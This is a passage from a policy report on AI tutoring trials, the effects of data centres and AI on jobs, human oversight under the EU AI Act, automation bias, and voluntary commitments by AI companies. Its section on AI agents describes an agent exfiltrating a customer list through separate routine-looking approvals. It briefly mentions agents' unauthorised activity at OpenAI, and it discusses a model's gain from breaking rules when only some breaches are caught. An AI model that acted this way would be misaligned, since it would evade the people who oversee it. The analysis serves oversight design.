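Results varied widely around the average. According to the trial's statistical model, a student who started one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Grade 8 scores rose by roughly 0.35 SD, but grade 7 scores fell by 0.08 SD. If Sierra Leone's government gave the tutor to every grade 7 class because of the average result, those students might not benefit. Google acknowledges that new educational technology often widens gaps in achievement, and says it wants to narrow them.

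Google had an interest in a good result, and its charitable arm and the Gates Foundation helped pay for the trial. As safeguards, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. But the trial compared a package of devices, pair work and AI with ordinary lessons, so it cannot isolate the AI's contribution.

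#### Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning platform Khan Academy. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use the platform and its tutor during daily remedial sessions.

The programme worked, but the tutor may have added little. Pupils gained about as much as earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all of them tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could use Khanmigo as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

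Khan Academy supplied data and guidance on the platform, but its founder, Sal Khan, says it did not design or run the study. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he emphasises a higher estimate, 0.14 SD, for a pupil who takes part for a full year. That is a legitimate estimate of what active participation might achieve, but a school district deciding whether to buy the programme should give more weight to the lower estimate, which includes pupils who left the remedial sessions as their maths improved. Neither estimate measures the effect of the AI tutor alone.

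Small gains can be worthwhile if they are cheap. The programme cost about $15 per pupil per year, and the remedial sessions already existed. At a gain of 0.07 SD, that is about $21 for each tenth of an SD. If a human tutor costs $3,000 a year and raises a pupil's score by 0.3 SD, a tenth of an SD costs $1,000. A district could reasonably buy the software on those figures, though it might do just as well with a version without AI.

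#### The University of Maryland

The university had built a study assistant that answered questions using each course's own materials. Before the university offered it to all 40,000 students, the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked researchers to test it. They randomly gave it to 15 of the 30 instructors. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compare sections of the same course and report that those with the assistant had lower grades and participated less in online coursework, by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss for first-generation students was more than twice that of their classmates.

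The fall in grades is hard to explain, because only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant. If it harmed only those who used it, their grades would need to have fallen by about 1.9 SD to produce the overall average of −0.29 SD. A fall that large would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such a large effect from so little use is not credible. Access may have changed courses in some other way. With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could also have produced part of the difference. The overall estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the trial is weak evidence that the assistant harmed anyone.

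It is better evidence that offering students a tool does not mean they will use it to learn. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one.

The university published an unfavourable result about its own product and acted on it. Rice, a co-author of the study, said in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) that the findings were unclear and that the university needed to understand what would make such tools effective. In October, the university was still withholding the assistant from the wider campus. The inconclusive test therefore delayed deployment, although neither Article 27 nor the UK framework would have required a delay. The delay probably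 did students little harm, since few had wanted to use the assistant.

#### Why the results differed

Students got the most from AI where teachers built it into lessons. In Sierra Leone, Gemini was part of the lesson, whereas pupils in Tennessee had to decide to ask for help and students in Maryland could ignore the assistant. Two other studies fit this explanation. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised written exams, so AI can help university students. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found the most promising results when AI help was part of a structured routine for practising maths, although these were only marginally significant.

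However, the trials differed in too many other ways to prove this. Half of the questions in the Sierra Leone tests covered topics that classes had studied during the trial, while Tennessee used the school district's standard maths assessment and Maryland used course grades. Some of Tennessee's comparison pupils also had maths software, which would make any extra benefit from Khanmigo harder to detect. The Tennessee trial also lasted long enough for the novelty to wear off, while students in Sierra Leone had little time to lose interest.

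### Data centres and jobs

A trial of an AI tutor measures its effects on students, but not on people who live near the data centre that runs it or people whose jobs depend on work that AI can do.

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

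The votes gave people who would bear a burden the power to refuse it, which none of the three impact assessments does. But they are a poor measure of net benefit, because a town has good reason to turn down a data centre whose users mostly live elsewhere, even if the country would gain from it. If enough towns refuse, developers may build where residents have less political influence. Developers could instead offer a town a larger share of the gain, for example by paying for new power lines or cutting residents' bills.

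The net effect on jobs is harder to calculate. The bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). It also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. These figures can't be combined into a net gain of 111,000 jobs, because the first is a running total of layoffs over three and a half years and the second compares employment with its expected level.

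The layoff figure also depends on the reasons companies give. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI to escape criticism. The figure leaves out people whom companies never hired because software could do the work. The figure for jobs created includes many construction jobs that will end when the buildings are finished, and it does not cover every job that AI may have created.

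Even a reliable net gain may be shared unfairly. Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. A graphic designer who loses a job in Chicago gains nothing when a contractor in rural Texas hires another electrician, unless somebody pays for retraining or the government taxes some of the gains to support the unemployed. Voters have been rejecting the data centre projects that create the construction jobs, so a policy that spares towns the burden of these projects would also eliminate some of those jobs.

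### Can anyone enforce a duty to benefit society?

Critics object that "benefit" is too vague to enforce. Almost any product benefits someone, and a company can always cite gains that have yet to arrive. A promise of large future benefits can also become an excuse for haste, since it makes time spent on testing seem to delay cures. M-25-21 carries some of this risk. It requires agencies to assess benefits, but it also urges them to "lean forward" on AI and remove bureaucratic obstacles.

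People can test claims of societal benefit if the claims are narrow. Nobody could prove that a company had broken a promise to transform education. But suppose it promised that students who used its tutor in two lessons a week for a term would score at least 0.2 standard deviations (SD) higher on an independent test than similar classes without it. Suppose it also promised that the weakest third would gain at least 0.1 SD. A school could write both targets into a contract and withhold payment if either was missed. Gemini's average result in Sierra Leone would have met the first target, but the weakest students there might well have missed the second.

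Testing such a claim need not take long. Google's trial ran for nine weeks, and Maryland's took one semester. Google argues that schools need quick answers because they are already deciding whether to use AI. A short trial cannot show whether gains last, and developers may release a new model before the results are ready. During the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro. But a school loses far less by waiting a term for evidence than by spending years on a tutor that teaches its students nothing.

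The choice of measure matters as much as the test. If a company can choose its measure after seeing the results, it will probably find something that improved. Registering a plan in advance makes this harder to hide. Google had planned to report results for five areas of maths, and had to explain that it dropped them because the tests contained too few questions on each. Researchers also need to measure possible harms that the developer has no reason to advertise. Liu and colleagues recorded participation as well as grades, and found that participation fell more than grades did.

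Some claims cannot be tested this way. No trial can establish whether AI drives human progress in general, and even if it does, that would not help a head teacher decide whether to buy a particular AI tutor for grade 7.

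## Human oversight: what it requires and when it fails

Human oversight includes a head teacher deciding not to buy an AI tutor after testing it, a doctor rejecting an AI system's diagnosis, and an engineer shutting down an agent that has begun deleting the wrong files. These people need different powers and different information, so a company's promise of "human oversight" means little unless it specifies which kind.

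### Three forms of oversight

People can approve each decision before it takes effect, monitor a running system and intervene when something goes wrong, or decide whether to use the system at all.

| | Approving each decision | Monitoring with power to intervene | Deciding whether to use the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the person act? | Before a decision takes effect | While the system runs | Before deployment, and again when new evidence arrives |
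| Example | A loan officer confirms or rejects each recommendation | A controller watches a fleet of delivery robots and can halt them | A council cancels a system that looks for benefit fraud |
| What can the person correct? | Single mistakes | Mistakes that show up in time | A system that does more harm than good |
| Main weakness | It takes a lot of time, and agreeing becomes a habit | People are poor at watching for rare events | The organisation may already have spent the money |

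Engineers often use "human in the loop" to mean that a person approves the system's decisions, and "human on the loop" to mean that a person monitors them. Companies use both phrases loosely. An employee who receives a list of decisions at the end of the day and cannot reverse any of them is not in the loop in any useful sense.

A person who approves decisions one by one has no control over cases that never reach them. If a hiring system narrows 1,000 applications to 50, a recruiter can read all 50 carefully without noticing that the system has rejected every applicant over 55. Someone who monitors the overall results could spot the pattern, but only someone with authority over the system's use could withdraw it.

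The Dumfries House Principles reserve some decisions for humans, such as convicting someone of a crime. A human needs at least to approve each of these decisions individually, and arguably needs to do more, because a judge who merely confirms a machine's verdict has hardly made the decision.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's main rules on human oversight, in *Article 14* (European Commission), require the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both. The safeguards must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

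The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it
- interpret its output correctly
- decline to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

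Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. There, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person requirement if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match by the police can lead to an arrest.

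Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly regulates how a system is designed. A bank could therefore buy a system with a well-designed override button and still employ overseers who never use it. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But neither article specifies how long an overseer should have for each decision, or what share of mistakes they should catch. Article 14 also requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is much weaker than requiring them to resist it.

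### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet: enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Time and competence matter to several of these, since a tired or hurried person may have all the relevant facts on a screen and still not take them in.

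Each condition can fail while the others hold. A nurse might oversee an AI system that recommends which patients a hospital should send home. The nurse can overrule it but must write a page of justification each time. The screen shows a risk score but not the blood test result that came back an hour ago. The nurse has forty patients to check before noon, and the hospital judges its wards by how many beds they free. The hospital could truthfully tell a regulator that a qualified professional can override every recommendation, but few nurses in that position would often override the system.

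Article 14 deals most directly with power and information. It does not address overseers' motives, an omission that experiments suggest matters. Motives are harder to legislate for because they depend on how the employer pays, promotes and criticises people.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals correct a biased system when they are free to overrule it. The experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), involved 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

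The researchers asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, which stood in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay, which stood in for creditworthiness. The researchers then trained AI systems on the results to predict who would do well. "Generic" systems used gender and nationality, and "fair" systems did not. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with generic advice, fair advice or no AI.

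Both generic systems strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that the screen showed the professionals the marks each applicant gained or lost for gender and nationality. The researchers also told them that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic advice as the fair advice. The generic system's bias against women and Italians carried over into their choices. The fair advice reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, Germans had tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italians that they preferred Italians, so the fair system did not remove prejudices its users already had.

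Participants followed both systems equally often, yet an earlier summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the centre that ran the study, reported that they largely ignored the AI's advice. Both findings can be true, because a system can shift the overall result by swaying a minority of decisions. If 100 choices between a man and a woman would have split evenly, and the system sways ten people who would have picked the woman, men are chosen 60 times and women 40, even though 90 people chose as they would have alone.

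Motives may explain part of the result. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, but nothing extra for being fair. In the hiring task, the generic system was about 91% accurate at predicting performance and the fair one about 85%, though the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants. A participant who cared only about money therefore had a reason to accept discriminatory advice. In later interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

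Participants found the set-up relevant to real situations but objected to the choice and weighting of applicant characteristics and to the format of the AI's recommendations. The experiment had no group that received biased advice without a warning, so it cannot show how much the warning helped. Some bias remained even though participants were warned, saw a clear display and were completely free to disagree with the AI. Together, these safeguards resemble much of what Article 14 requires.

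An American experiment found a larger effect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen job applicants for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, they selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, the people overseeing it did too, up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed by recommendations they considered poor or unimportant.

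### Automation bias in medicine

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

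| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. According to the review, the figures do not predict error rates in a hospital because the AI was simulated. They measure how doctors respond to advice they think comes from a machine.

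The Dratsch study compared good advice with bad, but hospitals also need to know how bad advice compares with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without any advice. Correct advice raised their chance of a right answer "by a factor of ten", which must refer to the odds, since a 50% chance cannot rise tenfold. A tenfold increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. An accurate system can therefore help doctors greatly on average while harming the patients whose cases it gets wrong.

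A 2025 trial in Pakistan suggests that training does not stop doctors from relying too much on AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for doctors whose recommendations were all correct. Part of this gap comes from the lack of good advice on three cases rather than harm from bad advice, and the trial had no group without AI to separate the two effects.

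Giving doctors more information has also had mixed results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias does not reliably fall when a system explains its answer in words or pictures, and that people sometimes trust wrong answers more. A fluent explanation of a mistake can be persuasive. People also defer to a system more when its output is hard to check, which is often when a hospital would most want a second opinion.

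Overseers can also fail by rejecting good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Either the doctors did not ask it the right questions or they did not believe its answers. However, written cases contain the relevant facts in an organized form, while a real patient may not mention the most important symptom until a doctor asks.

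Better ways of working might reduce both kinds of error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of AI that makes suggestions while a doctor talks to a patient, cites other research in which AI helped more when doctors had training or when it was part of a shared diagnostic routine. But its own results also showed signs of overreliance.

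### How many people would it take?

Even diligent overseers need enough time to review decisions. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and each review takes five minutes, checking them all would take 50,000 minutes, or about 104 eight-hour shifts, every day. Ten reviewers working eight hours each would have about 29 seconds per decision.

Many organisations check a sample instead. A 5% random sample contains 500 decisions and, on average, 10 of the 200 mistakes. Reviewers who catch 60% of mistakes will find about six.

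| What reviewers check | Shifts per day | Mistakes in the pile | Mistakes they catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 104 | 200 | 120 |
| A random 5% | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| The 5% about which the system is least certain, if these include 80 of the mistakes | 5 | 80 | 48 |

A random sample protects individuals poorly, since 194 people each day still receive a wrong decision, but it is a good way to monitor the system. If a faulty update tripled the daily mistakes to 600, reviewers would find about 18 a day instead of six, and a manager who tracked the number would soon notice the change. Checking uncertain cases helps more people for the same money, but it misses mistakes the system makes with high confidence. An organisation with six reviewers might reasonably do some of each.

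Full review can increase the number of mistakes, because reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions. If they overturn 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they create 196 new mistakes while fixing 120, and the total rises from 200 to 276. Before hiring 104 people, an organisation should therefore find out how often its reviewers are wrong when they disagree with the system.

The assumption that reviewers catch 60% may also be too high, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A good commercial system would be wrong much less often, so its users might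 catch an even smaller share of its mistakes.

This result is awkward for oversight, but it is not a reason to prefer worse systems. If an improved system made 20 mistakes a day and reviewers caught 40% of them, 12 would remain, compared with 80 under full review of the old system. The organisation should credit that gain to the improved system, not to the reviewers.

### What changes with AI agents

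A system that recommends loans produces one output for each applicant, and a person can decide whether to accept it. Each action an agent takes can change what it does next. If 50 agents together take 10,000 actions an hour, and a supervisor needs one minute to notice a problem and stop them, they will take about 167 more actions in that minute.

A company can require AI agents to ask permission before acting. But a person who has approved 200 harmless requests is likely to read the next one less carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. Approving steps separately also makes their combined effect harder to see. An agent might ask to open a list of customers, then to compress a file, then to send a file to an outside address. Each request looks routine, and a supervisor who sees them an hour apart, among requests from 49 other agents, may not realise that the customer list is leaving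 the company.

The usual remedy is to require approval only for actions that are serious or hard to undo, such as paying money, deleting records or writing to outsiders. If 80 of a company's 10,000 daily agent actions need approval, one person can review each for five minutes and finish within a shift. But somebody still has to decide which actions go on the list, and a rule that refers simply to "deleting files" doesn't distinguish deleting a temporary copy from deleting the only copy.

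As users gain experience with an AI agent, they appear to shift of their own accord from approving each action to monitoring the agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned where their attention was most useful, or they may have grown tired of approving actions and then had more to correct. The figures do not show whether the interruptions came in time.

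Stopping an agent halfway can cause harm too. An agent that is paying 1,000 employees might have paid 600 when a supervisor halts it. If nobody knows which 600, restarting the job could pay some people twice, while leaving it stopped would leave 400 unpaid. Article 14's requirement that a system halt "in a safe state" is therefore harder to meet for an agent than for a system that only gives advice. A safe design would record each payment as it happens, work in small batches and let a person resume from the last complete batch. It would also pass the stop order to any other agents that the first one had started.

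Supervisors also need to understand the activity they observe, because the ability to stop a system is of little use if they see no reason to stop it. Before the Hugging Face incident, people at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity but did not understand what it meant.

### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. Microsoft is trying to make these models easier to oversee by training them to cooperate. According to *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026), the code's single overriding objective is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI".

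The draft is more specific than most principles. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes its main requirements:

- A model must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people.
- It must keep its reasoning visible and must not hide its actions.
- It must stay within the task that the operator set, without expanding the goals.
- Any other AI system to which it hands work must follow limits at least as strict, and must also obey an order to shut down.
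- Some acts, including helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, are forbidden whatever the user or operator wants.

The requirement about delegating work addresses a problem that a simple stop button does not. If an agent has passed parts of a task to five others, halting only the first leaves five running. The draft also forbids certain acts to limit what a person can order, because a perfectly obedient model is only as safe as the person giving the orders.

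Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft would also count any breach of conduct as a failure. This reduces what a model gains from breaking a rule. For example, a model might finish 90 of 100 tasks within the rules and eight more by breaking them. Breaking the rules raises its score from 90 to 98 if its developer rewards every finished task, but leaves it at 90 if the developer counts those eight as failures. The method depends on catching the breaches. If the developer catches only half of them, the model still scores 94.

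Microsoft's approach could improve two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. A model that accepts shutdown gives an overseer more power, and one that keeps its reasoning visible gives the overseer more information. The approach does not address the overseer's time or motives. A bank could use a fully cooperative model and still give its staff 29 seconds to check each decision. The draft also leaves practical questions to whoever deploys the model, including who counts as "authorised". If an agent in a hospital pharmacy starts ordering the wrong drug at 3 a.m., it matters whether the night nurse can stop it or has to wake a manager.

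Microsoft acknowledges that the code does not replace other safety and legal processes, and Tilo lists several that would operate beside it, including monitoring, deployment controls and incident procedures. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the company was not yet training its models on the draft when it published it. Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and plans to use a revised version from 2027. Until then, nobody can test whether the code works. The relevant evidence will be how often the finished models obey an order to stop before completing a task. The code would not cover other companies' models, even when customers use them through Microsoft's products.

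### Two criticisms of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than having no such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials must be free to disagree with the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

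Green starts from evidence that people are generally bad at the job these policies give them. They follow poor advice, override good advice, and often cannot tell which is which. The policies let officials adopt flawed algorithms that they might otherwise have rejected as too inaccurate or unfair, on the understanding that a human will catch the mistakes. Since the human mostly will not, the public gets a system that the government should have refused, and a false sense of security about it.

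In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The score could not determine the sentence, and judges had to receive written warnings about the program's limits. The court relied on judges to weigh the score properly. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues suggests that a warning and the freedom to disagree may be weak protection, although judges have far more training and time than the participants, who chose between twelve pairs of strangers online.

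In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that oversight can also put the blame on the wrong person. She describes how a human operator who had little control over an accident can absorb the blame for it and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made their fatal errors after the automation had flown the aircraft for hours and then disengaged without warning, at the most difficult moment.

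A death in Arizona in 2018 fits the same pattern. A self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to recognise that she was crossing the car's path. Uber kept the car's own emergency braking switched off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, employed to take over if anything went wrong, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

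The driver was at fault, but Uber had assigned one person to watch the road for hours in case of a rare failure, and decades of research on automation had shown that people do this badly. An employer that assigns someone a task like this should share the blame when they fail at it.

Green's and Elish's criticisms both suggest why a company might be tempted to name a human overseer, who lets it sell a weaker system and gives it someone to blame if the system fails. Many people in business seem to have the faith in human oversight that worries Green. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one expert complained that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is checking it.

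### Testing oversight and giving it to institutions

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence, because removing the human does not repair a flawed system and people notice some things that software does not. The HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable when a case is ambiguous. A loan officer can ring an applicant and learn that a gap in earnings was due to an illness that is now over. It is difficult to know when a particular arrangement works, but an organisation can measure that.

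Green suggests that government agencies should bear the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. It would then have to submit the plan to public, democratic review. For example, an agency that says a caseworker will check every decision would have to test that claim.

Airports test their baggage screeners with software that inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners report them. A benefits office could do the same by slipping 100 decisions it knows are wrong into its caseworkers' queue over a month. If the caseworkers caught 60, the office could be fairly confident that they catch between 50% and 70% of such errors. It should also record how often they overturn correct decisions. Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which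 may keep caseworkers more alert. The planted errors must resemble the mistakes the system really makes, and the office must remove them before they affect anyone.

A test may show that no reviewer can do the job, in which case the office would need a better system, more time for each case, or a different form of oversight. Testing is also the best answer to Elish, because an employer that has measured its reviewers' performance at 60% cannot easily blame one of them for missing a mistake.

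Gaudeul and colleagues draw a similar lesson and want to move from individual reviewers to an integrated system of oversight. Organisations would give staff guidelines on when to override the AI, let them record their reasons, and show them data on their performance and biases. They would also monitor the decisions people and AI make together, because testing the AI alone would miss any bias that people add. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds training and a workplace culture that prioritises fairness to these measures.

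An institution can also have bad motives. Gaudeul and colleagues found that overseers often went along with an AI's bias when it matched their organisation's norms and objectives. A bank that profits from avoiding a poor district may willingly run both the lending system and the committee that reviews it. Institutional oversight works better if some of the overseers do not answer to the manager who bought the system and can stop its use without that manager's consent.

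A council could publicly promise to plant 100 errors a month in its benefits system, publish the share that its caseworkers catch, and suspend the system if that share falls below 80% for two months in a row. An auditor could check the records against the promise, and claimants would know what the council was supposed to do. To be able to suspend the system, the council would have to keep enough trained staff to decide claims by hand.

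## Whether voluntary commitments are kept

A council may promise to suspend its benefits system if caseworkers miss too many errors. Suspending it may mean paying for forty extra staff, and the council may delay if no law requires it to act. AI companies face the same temptation with far more money at stake. They have made several sets of public promises since 2023, and researchers have compared some of these with what the companies did.

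### What makes a promise costly to break

Suppose a company has promised a month of outside testing before each release. Keeping the promise costs $10 million in delayed sales. Breaking it would cost $40 million in lost business if people found out, and there is a 20% chance that they would. The expected cost of breaking the promise is $8 million, so a company that cared only about money would break it. If outside evaluators raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected cost would be $20 million, and the company would keep the promise. But if a rival were about to launch a similar product, a month's delay might cost $30 million, and the company would break the promise even with a 50% chance of discovery.

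Bad publicity is the usual penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment. It works when the breach is easy to see, such as when a developer launches a model without the safety report it promised, and when customers can switch to a company that behaves better. The penalty is weaker if every company skips the report, because none looks worse than the others.

Customers can also write a promise into a contract and sue if the supplier breaks it. Large buyers, such as governments, have the most power to insist on this. In May 2026, the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). But a buyer may want a company to abandon its promise, and a supplier that refuses risks losing the work to a rival. Earlier in 2026, the department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the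 company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Investors care about a promise if breaking it would reduce the value of their shares, and the law protects them from false statements. In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. But investors who expect to profit from an early launch have little reason to complain if a company skips a test.

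Employees often know about a broken promise before anyone else, and a company that depends on a few hundred specialists cannot easily ignore them. In 2018, thousands of Google's staff protested against its work on software that analysed drone footage for the US military. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that pledge less than seven years later, in February 2025, and two of its leaders wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI.

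Companies may also keep promises because they hope to avoid stricter laws, but only if they think such laws are likely. In September 2026, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The threat of regulation grew in November, when the Democrats won control of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers to question developers about how they test and monitor models (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell regulators. That is sound advice, but a cautious lawyer might follow it by replacing a specific promise, such as "we will test every model for a month", with a vague one, such as "we aim to test models appropriately".

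Regulators can use consumer-protection law to punish a false claim even when no law required the company to make it. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it to be 53% accurate. Penalties can be much larger for a company that is already under an order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier FTC order about its privacy promises.

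Laws against deception work best against false statements of fact, such as a company's claim that it tested a model for a month. A company that sincerely promised to test its next model and later changed its mind may not have deceived anyone. Enforcement also depends on who is in power. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a review of FTC orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

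Rivals could reduce competitive pressure by making a promise together. If three companies each delay a launch by a month, none falls behind the others. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals, partly because companies could use a "safety" agreement to keep prices high or keep better products off the market. AI companies have asked for exemptions to agree on limits to development. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that want these exemptions while asking for more safety rules. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller takes a lawyer's view that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

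### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people identify AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and use AI to address major problems such as climate change.

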